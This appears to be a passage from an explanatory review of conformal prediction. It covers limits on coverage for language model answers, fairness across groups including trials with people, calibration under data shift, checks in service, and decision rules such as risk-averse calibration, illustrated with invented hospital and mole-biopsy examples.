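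*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how low the ceiling can be. The method samples 50 answers per question and groups them by meaning, and each group counts as one item in the set. The table gives four of the results on factual questions, at a target coverage of 90%.

| Model and questions | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average set |
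| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 53% | 53% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 37% | 37% | 1.77 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, SimpleQA | 21% | 21% | 1.66 |

In each row, the sets contained every right answer that the model had produced, so better calibration could not have improved coverage. A larger model helped only a little, raising the share of all questions with a right answer among the samples from 61% (Qwen3-8B) to 66% (Qwen3-32B). Both models are small by current standards. A stronger one would presumably raise this limit on coverage, but would not remove it.

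The set sizes are more worrying for anyone who wants to use size as a signal. In ordinary classification, a weak model produces large sets, so a person can take the size as a warning. In this table, the weakest result has the smallest sets. A model that repeats the same wrong answer 50 times produces a singleton, and a system like KnowNo would act on it.

Azizi tries two remedies. One is a classifier that predicts, from the question alone, whether the samples will include a right answer. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it approved, against 65% on all questions in the same tests. Coverage was still well short of 90% because the classifier approved many questions that the model couldn't answer. If 20% of the approved questions have no right answer among the samples, coverage on the approved questions can't exceed 80%.

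The other remedy is to add a label meaning that the right answer may be missing. The label counts as correct when none of the samples is right. With it, the sets reached 92%, but the label appeared on 46% of questions and was justified on only 57% of those. People who see the warning this often, and often find it wrong, may soon ignore it. Without the label, as Azizi warns, people may trust the answers too readily if they believe the 90% applies to every question.

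## Coverage within groups and after the data change

People can misread a 90% guarantee in the same way when the labels come from a fixed list, because 90% coverage over all cases need not mean 90% for any particular kind of case. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 75 and 20% are older. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones, overall coverage is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 of the 800 younger ones and 60 of the 200 older ones get a set without their true diagnosis. (The numbers about this hospital are again invented.)

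The gap arises because both groups share one threshold. If the classifier learned mostly from younger patients, it gives older patients' true diagnoses higher scores, so more of those scores exceed the threshold. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shared threshold unavoidably distorts coverage when the groups' scores differ.

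### Why no method can promise coverage for each individual

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every individual patient, or more exactly, among all possible patients with the same record. No method can promise this for every possible population and still give useful sets if records vary so finely that no two are identical. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof:

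1. Take any patient record and any diagnosis, however absurd the combination.
2. Imagine a second population that matches the real one, except that a tiny share of its patients have exactly this record and this diagnosis.
3. In the second population, everyone with this record has the absurd diagnosis. A method that keeps its promise there must include that diagnosis at least 90% of the time.
4. If the added share is tiny enough, calibration data from the two populations will almost always look the same. The method can't tell them apart, so it must also include the absurd diagnosis at least 90% of the time in the real population.

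The argument applies to each of the ten diagnoses, so every patient's set must contain at least nine of them on average. A system could do as well by ignoring the patients and showing the full list 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes the equivalent result for numerical predictions, where the intervals have infinite expected length.

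Extra assumptions about the data, such as smoothness, can avoid this result, but *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that real data often violate them.

### Separate thresholds for groups or labels

The proof relies on records that never recur, but new patients often belong to a group such as "patients over 75", so a hospital can calibrate on that group's members alone. In this method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, the hospital sorts the calibration cases by group, computes a threshold for each group, and applies the one that matches the new patient. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the usual coverage proof gives at least 90% coverage in every group.

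The same method works for labels, with one change. The new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so the system compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with a threshold set from past patients who had that diagnosis. Pneumonia, for example, enters the set if its score is no higher than the pneumonia threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% among patients with each diagnosis.

Separate thresholds need more data. With a 90% target, a label needs at least nine calibration cases, or it appears in every patient's set. Nine cases still leave coverage very uncertain. With 200 older patients in the calibration data, the standard deviation of their coverage is 2.1 percentage points, and with 50 it is 4.2. To reduce it to one point for each of the 20 combinations of ten diagnoses and two age groups, the hospital would need about 900 cases per combination, or 18,000 in total. Gao, Gilbert and Han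 (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Efficiency in Conformal Inference*, warn that separate calibration often gives small groups excessively large sets.

Women and men can also have equal coverage overall but unequal coverage within an occupation. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built sets that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, with separate thresholds for women and men. Among surgeons, coverage for women and men still differed by 16.1 percentage points. Adjusting the scores slightly for each combination of gender and occupation, then calibrating by gender as before, cut the gap to 9.0 points and added only 0.012 labels to the average set. This method can't raise coverage for women in every occupation if their overall coverage stays fixed, because raising it in one occupation lowers it in another.

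All these methods need someone to choose the groups. Xu and colleagues' method instead searches for subgroups that need protection, including ones defined by complicated combinations of features.

### Trials of equal coverage with 600 people

Romano, Barber and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in 2020, and most researchers accepted it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether it leads to fairer decisions. They preregistered three trials, each with 200 people from Prolific:

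- **Photographs.** Choose a person's occupation from 20 labels after seeing a photograph for one second. The groups were the apparent ages of the people shown, and the classifier was CLIP ViT-L/14.
- **Biographies.** Choose the occupation described in a short biography from 10 labels. The groups were women and men, and the classifier used BERT, a language model from 2018.
- **Recordings.** Choose the emotion in an actor's voice from 8 labels. The groups were female and male actors, and the classifier was a version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020.

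Each trial randomly assigned 50 people to each of four arms. People in one arm worked without help. Those in the other three saw conformal sets with a single threshold, conformal sets with a threshold for each group, or "average-k" sets. An average-k set contains every label whose probability is above a cut-off. The researchers tuned this cut-off to reach about 90% coverage, but that coverage has no formal guarantee. Each person judged 50 cases. As in Cresswell and colleagues' 2024 trial, people practised first, learned the right answer after each case and could choose an answer outside the set.

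The next table gives each group's gain as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without them. If people are right 60% of the time without sets, an odds ratio of 1.37 means they are right about 67% of the time with sets, and 0.91 means about 58%.

| Group | Average-k sets | One threshold | Threshold for each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, under 25 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
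| Photographs, 25 to 65 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, over 65 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings, women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings, men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Sets usually helped, but they helped some groups more than others. The next table compares the groups on each task. "Inequality of gains" is the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, so 1.00 means all groups gained equally.

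| Task and sets | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average set size | Inequality of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photographs, one threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, threshold for each group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies, one threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, threshold for each group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
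| Recordings, average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Recordings, one threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings, threshold for each group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Compared with a single threshold, separate thresholds narrowed the coverage gap on all three tasks but made the accuracy gains less equal. For photographs, the difference in gains between the most and least helped age groups rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

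The evidence is weaker for particular groups than for the overall pattern. Only 6.5% of the test photographs showed someone over 65, so participants in each arm gave only about 160 answers about that group. Neither of the 0.91 figures differs significantly from 1, so it isn't clear that the sets did harm. Cresswell and colleagues report the inequality of gains without a significance test. If both kinds of conformal set were equally unfair, separate thresholds would come out worse on all three tasks by chance about one time in eight.

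### Why equal coverage widened the gaps

With a single threshold, the group that is harder to classify usually gets lower coverage. Raising that coverage with the same classifier and score requires adding labels to the group's sets. The easier group's coverage is above the target, so when each group has its own threshold, the easier group's is lower and its sets become shorter. The people judging these cases then get longer lists for the harder group than for the easier one.

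Smaller sets help more, as the 2024 trial had already found. In the 2025 trials, the researchers compared the most and least helped groups for each task and kind of set. The inequality in gains rose and fell with differences in set size and in the share of singletons, but not with differences in coverage. The researchers therefore recommend equalising the average set size or the share of singletons across groups, instead of coverage.

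This correlation is based on nine points from three tasks, and one of those points fits poorly. The average-k sets for biographies had nearly identical average sizes for women and men, but women's biographies gained much more, so equal set sizes are evidently not enough to produce equal gains.

### What equal set sizes do to the harder group

Making sets the same size for both groups also removes the coverage guarantee for the group with harder cases. Suppose the 200 older patients need an average of 4.5 diagnoses per set to reach 90% coverage, while the younger patients need two. Cutting the older patients' sets to two might reduce their coverage to 70%. Sixty of them, instead of 20, would then get a set that omits their true diagnosis.

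How much this matters depends on whether the doctor must answer from the set. Suppose short sets contain the true diagnosis for 70% of older patients and long sets for 90%. Suppose also that when the set contains the diagnosis, the doctor picks it 90% of the time from a short set and 75% of the time from a long one. If the doctor must answer from the set, accuracy for older patients is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% with short sets and 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% with long ones. Older patients do better with long sets in this example, even if younger patients gain more. The trials did not test this because participants could answer outside the set.

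The hospital could instead equalise sizes by lengthening the younger patients' sets. That would keep everyone's coverage but make the sets less useful to the younger patients without helping the older ones. It would still count as an improvement under a measure based only on differences in gains, and a system that helped nobody would score perfectly on that measure.

Equal set size therefore seems unwise as the only target. Under strict use, a minimum coverage for each group is worth keeping. Under any rule, the hospital should measure each group's accuracy with and without sets, and stop showing doctors sets for any group whose patients do worse with them. Where possible, the best remedy is to improve the classifier on the harder group, because this can both raise coverage and shorten the sets.

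A compromise is to limit the coverage gap without closing it. *FedCF* (2025), by Vadlamani and colleagues, describes a framework in which the designer sets the largest acceptable gap. The system raises thresholds until the gap is within that limit, so overall coverage never falls below its target.

### Later tests of equal set size

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the recommendation further in *Beyond Procedure*, though not independently, since Cresswell is one of the team. They compared five ways of building conformal sets on the same three tasks and on a fourth, predicting income brackets from census data. Language models such as GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, made the decisions in place of people.

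On all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to produce more equal gains, while those with smaller coverage gaps tended to produce less equal gains. Each trend line is based on only five methods. On two tasks, the method with the most equal gains also had the largest sets and improved accuracy the least, so equality alone is not enough to judge a system.

Liu and colleagues favour a method that sets a threshold for each cluster of similar labels and ignores which group a person belongs to. It gave fairly equal gains and was more useful than the method with the longest sets.

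Results from the language models matched those from people on which conformal method was fairer, but not on how much fairer it was. The next table shows how much larger the odds ratio was for the best-served group than for the worst-served group.

| Task | People: one threshold / separate | Language model: one threshold / separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 26% / 51% | 9% / 38% |
| Biographies | 12% / 33% | 6.9% / 8.1% |
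| Recordings | 1% / 28% | 11% / 79% |

Liu and colleagues present the language models as a cheap first test, not a replacement for trials with people. That seems right, given how much the sizes differ.

Average set size can mislead in the same way as average coverage. In an invented example, 80% of group A's cases are easy, with sets averaging 1.5 labels, and the rest are hard, with sets averaging 4.0, so the group's overall average is 2.0. Only 40% of group B's cases are easy, with sets averaging 1.4, and its hard cases average 3.8, so its overall average is 2.84. Group B has larger sets overall but smaller sets for both easy and hard cases. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao and colleagues found many such reversals in real data, but most of the strong ones disappeared when the researchers reweighted the groups to make their cases comparable. A hospital should therefore compare set sizes among similar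 cases before it tries to equalise set sizes across groups.

### When new cases differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If older patients rise from 20% to 50% of the total, coverage with a single threshold falls to 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 70% = 82.5%. Separate thresholds for each age group keep it at 90%, because they give 90% coverage within each group. Thresholds for each label similarly maintain coverage when flu becomes more common, as long as the classifier's scores for patients with flu follow the same distribution as before.

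Separate thresholds for each group do not help when the cases within a group change, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or the images are blurred, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

A hospital with labelled data from several sources can keep its coverage guarantee without knowing which source a new patient resembles. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) starts from a method that keeps a label if calibration on any one source would keep it. The guarantee holds whichever source the patient comes from, because the set includes every label that calibration on that source would keep. The sets are longer because they combine the labels from every source.

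*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* mentions two other kinds of remedy: reweighting the calibration data and adjusting the threshold as results come in.

#### Reweighting the calibration cases

Reweighting, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced for conformal prediction in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. A case's weight is its kind's share of new cases divided by that kind's share of calibration cases. The threshold is the lowest score for which calibration cases scoring at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight.

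Suppose four of the hospital's 19 calibration patients are over 75, including the two whose true diagnoses have the highest scores, 0.83 and 0.95. If the share of older patients then rises from 21% to 44%, each older patient counts three times as much as a younger one. The calibration weights total 15 + 12 = 27, and a new older patient brings the total to 30. The threshold must therefore cover 90% of that, a weight of 27. Scores up to 0.83 cover only 24, so the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

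The method assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that patients with the same record still have the same chances of each diagnosis. A new virus that causes familiar symptoms would break this assumption. Every kind of case that occurs after the change must also appear in the calibration data, because weighting cannot make up for missing kinds.

The weights must also be correct. Developers usually estimate them by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which requires new cases but not their labels. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of cases. A standard measure of this number is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 27²/51, so the 19 patients provide about as much information as 14 equally weighted patients.

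#### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Gibbs and Candès proposed a rule in 2021 that needs no assumption about how the data change. After each case, the system updates its working miss rate:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each success raises the working rate by 0.1 percentage points, which tends to shorten later sets, and each miss lowers it by 0.9 points, which tends to lengthen them. The rate is stable when there are nine successes for every miss.

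Adding up the updates over T cases shows why this works:

average miss rate − target = (starting rate − final rate) / (γ × T).

The working rate can't fall much below zero, because at zero the system shows the full list, which never misses. If the working rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate after 1,000 cases is therefore at most about 1.1 percentage points above the target, no matter how the data change.

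This coverage guarantee is only an average over time. The misses could all occur in one bad week or in one group of patients. The system also needs the true label for every case, preferably before the next one arrives. If the hospital takes six weeks to confirm a diagnosis, the threshold reflects patients from six weeks ago.

### When decisions determine which labels are recorded

Both remedies can fail if the system affects which true labels the hospital later learns. Suppose the sets omit the true diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors mostly order tests for diagnoses in the set. For 60 of the 100, no one orders the test that would reveal the mistake, and the hospital records a wrong diagnosis from the set as the true one. The records then show only 40 misses, so coverage looks like 96% when it is 90%.

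If the hospital uses these records to adjust its threshold, it will conclude that the sets are longer than necessary and shorten them. Doctors will then test for fewer diagnoses and find even fewer mistakes, so true coverage could keep falling while recorded coverage stays near its target. Automatically accepting singletons makes this worse because no one examines those cases.

The hospital can avoid this by choosing some patients at random for a full set of tests, whatever their prediction set contains. The doctor who makes the final diagnosis for these patients should not see the set. If some patients are more likely to be tested than others, the hospital should weight each tested patient by the inverse of their chance of being tested. For example, a patient with a 5% chance counts as 20 patients. This works only if every patient has a known chance above zero.

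### Checks in service

The random sample also supplies the labels for routine checks of coverage by group, true label and set size. The number of cases needed depends on how large a fall in coverage the hospital wants to detect. The next table assumes a 90% target, a one-sided test at the 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| True coverage | Labelled cases needed in each category |
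| --- | --- |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 70% | about 20 |

A hospital can choose patients by group or set size because it knows both before any tests. It doesn't yet know their true diagnoses, so rare diagnoses need a much larger sample.

| Check for a fall to 80% | Share of patients | Patients to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients over 75 | 20% | 70 from the group, or 350 at random |
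| Sets of five or more labels | 10% | 70 with such sets, or 700 at random |
| Patients with pulmonary embolism | 2% | 3,500 at random |

Few hospitals could fully test 3,500 patients for one check. For rare diagnoses, combining results over several years or grouping similar conditions is more realistic, although either could hide a recent fall in coverage.

Coverage for a group, label or set size may have been below 90% from the start, so a low result does not always mean that something has changed. The hospital should run the same checks before introducing the system and compare later results with those. If long sets are less reliable than short ones, doctors need to know, even if nothing has changed.

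Running many checks also causes false alarms. With 20 categories tested at the 5% level, about one will raise an alarm by chance each time. Dividing the 5% by 20 avoids most of these, but each category then needs about 140 cases instead of 70 to detect a fall in coverage to 80%.

The hospital can watch for some warning signs without labels by tracking the average set size, the share of singletons and the share of empty sets every day for each group. A sudden change suggests that the patients or the equipment have changed, and is a reason to test more patients immediately. Steady figures are less informative because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a new kind of case and still produce small sets.

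## Acting on a set when some errors cost more than others

A coverage check counts every set that omits the true label as one miss, whether that label is a harmless mole or a melanoma. Choosing the threshold that makes people most accurate also weights all errors equally. In medicine, some errors do much more harm than others, and a doctor usually has to choose an action as well as a diagnosis.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that coverage doesn't determine this choice. The doctor can see which labels are plausible but not how plausible each one is, so the best way to use the set is "underdefined".

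### One mole, two actions

Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph of a mole and decides whether to order a biopsy or wait. The table gives the loss for each outcome in arbitrary units. The last column is the expected loss if the mole has a 3% chance of being malignant. (These numbers, and all those about moles below, are invented.)

| Action | Loss if benign | Loss if malignant | Expected loss at 3% |
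| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsy | 1 | 2 | 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.60 |

At 3%, waiting is better. If the chance of malignancy is p, the expected loss is 1 + p for a biopsy and 20p for waiting, so a biopsy is better when p exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%.

Now suppose the doctor sees only the set {benign, malignant}. She might see the same set if the chance of malignancy were 40%, when waiting would have an expected loss of 8 and a biopsy 1.4. A cautious doctor could use the worst-case rule, which is to choose the action whose worst loss among the labels in the set is smallest. With {benign, malignant}, the worst loss is 2 for a biopsy and 20 for waiting, so she orders a biopsy. With {benign}, it is 1 for a biopsy and 0 for waiting, so she waits. Under this rule, she therefore orders a biopsy for the 3% mole, even though waiting has the lower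 expected loss.

### How a person might use the set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes a decision problem by its possible states (here, benign and malignant), the available actions, the loss for each combination, and the information the person sees. It uses as a benchmark an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of a prediction set is how much seeing it lowers this decision-maker's expected loss. Under this framework, whether a decision is sound depends on the information available at the time, so waiting on a mole with a 3% chance of being malignant is sound even if it turns out to be malignant.

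Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 moles, 50 of them malignant. Its system lists "benign" for every mole and adds "malignant" when the predicted probability of malignancy is at least 2%, a threshold chosen so that 90% of malignant moles get the "malignant" label.

| Set | Moles | Malignant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {benign} | 700 | 5 (0.7%) |
| {benign, malignant} | 300 | 45 (15%) |

The next table shows the total loss if the doctor follows each of five strategies. Four of them use the sets in ways adapted from *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

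| Strategy | With {benign} | With {benign, malignant} | Loss for 1,000 moles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the set and use the 5% base rate | Wait | Wait | 1,000 |
| Use the clinic's records for each set | Wait | Biopsy | 445 |
| Treat all labels in the set as equally likely | Wait | Biopsy | 445 |
| Guard against the worst label in the set | Wait | Biopsy | 445 |
| Apply the "90%" to the set at hand | Biopsy | Wait | 1,605 |

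The value of the sets is 555, the difference between the first two rows. The worst-case rule gets all of this value without using the records, although it would not with every set of losses or every threshold. If the clinic listed "malignant" for every mole, the rule would send all 1,000 for a biopsy, with a loss of 1,050, which is slightly worse than having no system.

Treating the labels as equally likely leads to the same decisions as the worst-case rule here only because the loss from a missed cancer is so large. If that loss were 2.5 instead of 20, assuming equal chances would lead to waiting (an average loss of 1.25, against 1.5 for a biopsy), while the worst-case rule would still lead to a biopsy (a maximum loss of 2, against 2.5 for waiting).

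The doctor in the last row starts from the 5% base rate and uses the set to check it. When she sees {benign}, she gives "malignant" the remaining 10%, which makes a biopsy look better than waiting. When she sees both labels, which rules nothing out, she stays at 5% and waits. She is confusing the share of malignant moles whose sets include "malignant" with the chance that a mole is benign when its set leaves that label out. The clinic could prevent this mistake by telling doctors how many past moles with each set were malignant.

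People may also use sets in less formal ways. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment seem to have considered labels similar to those in the set. A busy doctor may investigate only the diagnoses in the set when there are too many possible ones to check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* also cites interviews from 2022 in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend mainly on whether a serious condition is in the set.

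Prediction sets can help only people whose knowledge is incomplete, since a doctor who already knew exactly how a mole's appearance relates to malignancy would gain nothing from one. That incomplete knowledge also makes it hard to predict how people will use a set.

### The case for guarding against the worst label

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) formally defend the worst-case rule in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They accept that calibrated probabilities are the right information for someone who wants the best average result. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 3% of the moles given a 3% chance of being malignant are malignant. But they argue that prediction sets are the right information for people who are risk-averse in a particular sense.

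A risk-averse person, in this sense, judges each action by its value at risk, a measure from finance. In terms of losses, this is the smallest limit that the loss has at least a 1 − α probability of not exceeding. The table applies this measure to the 3% mole.

| α | Limit for waiting | Limit for a biopsy | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | Biopsy |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | Wait |

At α = 2%, the limit has to hold at least 98% of the time. A limit of 0 for waiting would hold only 97% of the time, so the limit has to be 20. At α = 5%, the limit has to hold at least 95% of the time, so it can be 0.

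These limits depend on each patient's true probabilities, which nobody knows. Kiyani and colleagues therefore relax the requirement in the same way as conformal prediction. The system sets a limit on each patient's loss, and these limits must hold for at least 1 − α of all patients. The aim is to make the average limit as low as possible.

The argument for the worst-case rule assumes a doctor who knows only the set and its coverage. Whichever action she chooses, the true label could be the listed label that is worst for that action without violating the coverage guarantee, so she can't safely promise a limit below that action's worst listed loss. Her best option is the action whose worst listed loss is lowest, which is the one the worst-case rule picks. The formal result holds for any α below 50%.

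One might expect a doctor who knows the full probabilities to do better than one who sees only a set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that she can't improve on her average limit, provided the designer builds the sets for her losses. The idea is as follows:

1. Take the best possible policy, with an action and a limit for each patient.
2. For each patient, list every label for which that action keeps the loss within the limit. If the policy waits with a limit of 0, the set is {benign}. If it orders a biopsy with a limit of 2, the set is {benign, malignant}.
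3. The limits hold for at least 1 − α of patients, so these sets contain the truth for at least 1 − α of them.
4. Applying the worst-case rule to these sets gives limits at least as good as those of the original policy.

#### How to build sets for this purpose

Kiyani and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), puts coverage where it raises the limits least. For a mole with malignancy probability p, leaving "malignant" out of the set allows a limit of 0. Adding it raises the limit to 2, but also adds p to the chance that the set contains the correct label. RAC gives coverage a weight, β, and adds the label when β × p is greater than 2. With β = 100, "malignant" enters the set when p exceeds 2%, as at the clinic.

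Calibration then finds the lowest weight on coverage at which the sets reach the target coverage, and the usual coverage guarantee applies. With more labels and actions, the sets may no longer follow a simple probability threshold. Raising the target coverage can remove a label from a set, because a different action may become best and the set for that action may not include the label.

#### What the rule ignores

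In this example, RAC would build the same sets and recommend the same actions if the loss for a missed cancer were 20,000 instead of 20, because value at risk limits how often the loss exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Calling this "risk-averse" is standard in finance, but a patient who is afraid of cancer might reasonably object to the term.

Rare labels are also a problem, because the coverage requirement is an average over all patients. Only 5% of the clinic's moles are malignant, so a system could meet a 95% target by giving every patient the set {benign} and recommending waiting for all of them. The sets in the example correspond to a target of 99.5%, since only five of the 1,000 omit the true label.

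*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) measures this problem on 15 datasets where one of the two classes is rare. With a single threshold, coverage of the rare class fell below 1% when the imbalance was extreme. Separate thresholds for each class raised it to 92.2% on average, against a target of 90%. When the researchers combined these sets with a table of losses and the option of human review, the expected loss was lower than with a probability cut-off tuned to the same losses. Some of that advantage may come from the option of review, which the cut-off did not have. The benchmark also assigns review a fixed loss and an assumed error rate, so it doesn't show how real people would respond to the sets.

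#### A test on chest X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays in four categories: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The classifier was Inception-v3, a 2015 design, and the possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. They scored each action for each category from 0 to 10. For a COVID-19 patient, quarantine scored 10, testing 8, antibiotics 3 and no action 0.

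One test compared RAC with a policy that first calibrated the probabilities and then chose the action with the highest expected score. This policy had the best average score, but it chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. RAC, with α = 2%, did so for under 10%, and its average score was less than 5% lower. In a similar test on film recommendations, RAC with α = 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but its average score was 15% lower. A program made all the decisions in both tests.

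The 60% figure depends on the scores, so it is a weaker argument against probabilities than it sounds. If the only possibilities are COVID-19 and a normal X-ray, taking no action has the highest expected score once the chance of a normal X-ray exceeds about 57%. A hospital that finds this policy unacceptable has probably set the harm of untreated COVID-19 too low, and it could change the scores while keeping the probabilities.

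### Counting losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address the rule's failure to account for rare disasters. They also assume that the person knows only the set and its coverage, but they minimize the worst-case expected loss instead of the limit on loss.

Suppose the set omits the true label with a probability of at most α. For any action, the most harmful possibility puts a probability of 1 − α on the worst label inside the set and α on the worst label outside it. If every label outside is milder than the worst one inside, the most harmful possibility puts all the probability inside. In both situations, the expected loss is

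worst loss inside + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

The person computes this number for each action and chooses the action with the lowest number. For a mole with the set {benign}, the numbers are 20α for waiting and 1 + α for a biopsy.

| α | Waiting | Biopsy | Wang and Dobriban's rule | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.20 | 1.01 | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.05 | Wait | Wait |
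| 10% | 2.00 | 1.10 | Biopsy | Wait |

The decision changes at α = 5.3%, where the expected losses were also equal, because α is used as the probability of malignancy when "malignant" is the only label outside the set. A larger loss for a missed cancer lowers this threshold. If that loss were 200, the rule would select a biopsy for any α above about 0.5%.

When the set is {benign, malignant}, the new rule has nothing to add for omitted labels. The numbers are 20 for waiting and 2 for a biopsy, so the doctor orders a biopsy even if the chance of malignancy is only 3%. The new rule corrects the worst-case rule when it is too relaxed about omitted labels, but not when it is too cautious about listed ones.

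The choice of α can change who gets a biopsy. Wang and Dobriban's theorem assumes that coverage is at least 1 − α for each patient record. No method can guarantee this in general, so in practice they use average coverage. The clinic missed 10% of malignant moles, but only 0.7% of the moles with the set {benign} were malignant. Using 10% in the formula would send all 1,000 patients for a biopsy, while using 0.7% would let the 700 with the set {benign} wait. A hospital should measure how often each kind of set omits the true diagnosis before it uses this rule.

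#### Sets and results under the new rule

Wang and Dobriban also build sets to suit the rule, using Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). Suppose the set leaves out "malignant" for the mole with a 3% chance of being malignant, and the doctor waits. RAC's limit on the loss is 0 because it excludes outcomes outside the set. ROCP uses the expected loss, which is 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. Like RAC, it gives coverage a weight and calibrates that weight to reach the target.

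They repeated the X-ray test with 20 random splits of the data. With losses equivalent to Kiyani and colleagues' scores, ROCP made fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for a serious condition) than RAC, but its average loss was slightly higher. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the lowest average loss but many more critical mistakes than either method.

They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, so the loss for taking no action on a COVID-19 patient rose from 10 to 100, while the loss for additional testing stayed at 2. RAC's average loss now rose sharply as α increased. ROCP's stayed stable, and it almost eliminated critical mistakes. The pattern was similar in a simplified driving task with a detector that looked for nearby vehicles and people, where RAC's average loss began to rise once α exceeded about 3%.

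This is good evidence that losses outside the set matter when some errors are extremely harmful. It is weaker evidence for preferring sets to probabilities, because even with the tenfold losses, ROCP only came close to the average loss of the policy based on calibrated probabilities. The higher losses also make that policy more cautious. For a patient with either COVID-19 or a normal X-ray, it recommends no action only if the chance of a normal X-ray is at least about 94%, up from 57%. No people took part, as in Kiyani and colleagues' tests.

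### When the action changes the outcome

A biopsy doesn't change whether a mole is malignant, but it can change what happens to the patient. Suppose the system predicts whether the patient will have cancer that has spread within five years. The losses might then be as follows:

| Action | Cancer has not spread | Cancer has spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 21 |

If the system gives one set of outcomes for both actions, based on all past patients regardless of what their doctors did, the rules so far always favour waiting. A biopsy costs 1 more than waiting in either column, because its only benefit is making the second column less likely, and a single set can't show that benefit.

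*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) solves this by giving each action its own set. The set might be {not spread, spread} after waiting and {not spread} after a biopsy. The worst loss in each set is 20 for waiting and 1 for a biopsy, so the doctor orders the biopsy.

When each action has its own set, guaranteeing 90% coverage for each set does not guarantee 90% coverage for the chosen action's set. The set for waiting might be wrong for 10% of patients and the set for a biopsy wrong for a different 10%. The rule favours whichever action looks safer, and a set that wrongly omits a bad outcome makes its action look safe. In the worst case, the chosen action's set could be wrong for 20% of patients.

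Zheng and Jin instead require that the set for the chosen action contain the outcome that follows at least 1 − α of the time. They call this policy-coupled coverage, because it depends on a policy that itself depends on the sets. They prove that it justifies the worst-case rule here in the same sense as ordinary coverage did for Kiyani and colleagues. Their method breaks the circle in three steps, each using a separate part of the past data:

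1. Train a model to predict the outcome of each action.
2. Use the model's predictions to fix a policy that recommends an action for each patient.
3. Calibrate the sets on past patients whose doctor happened to choose the recommended action, weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of that choice.

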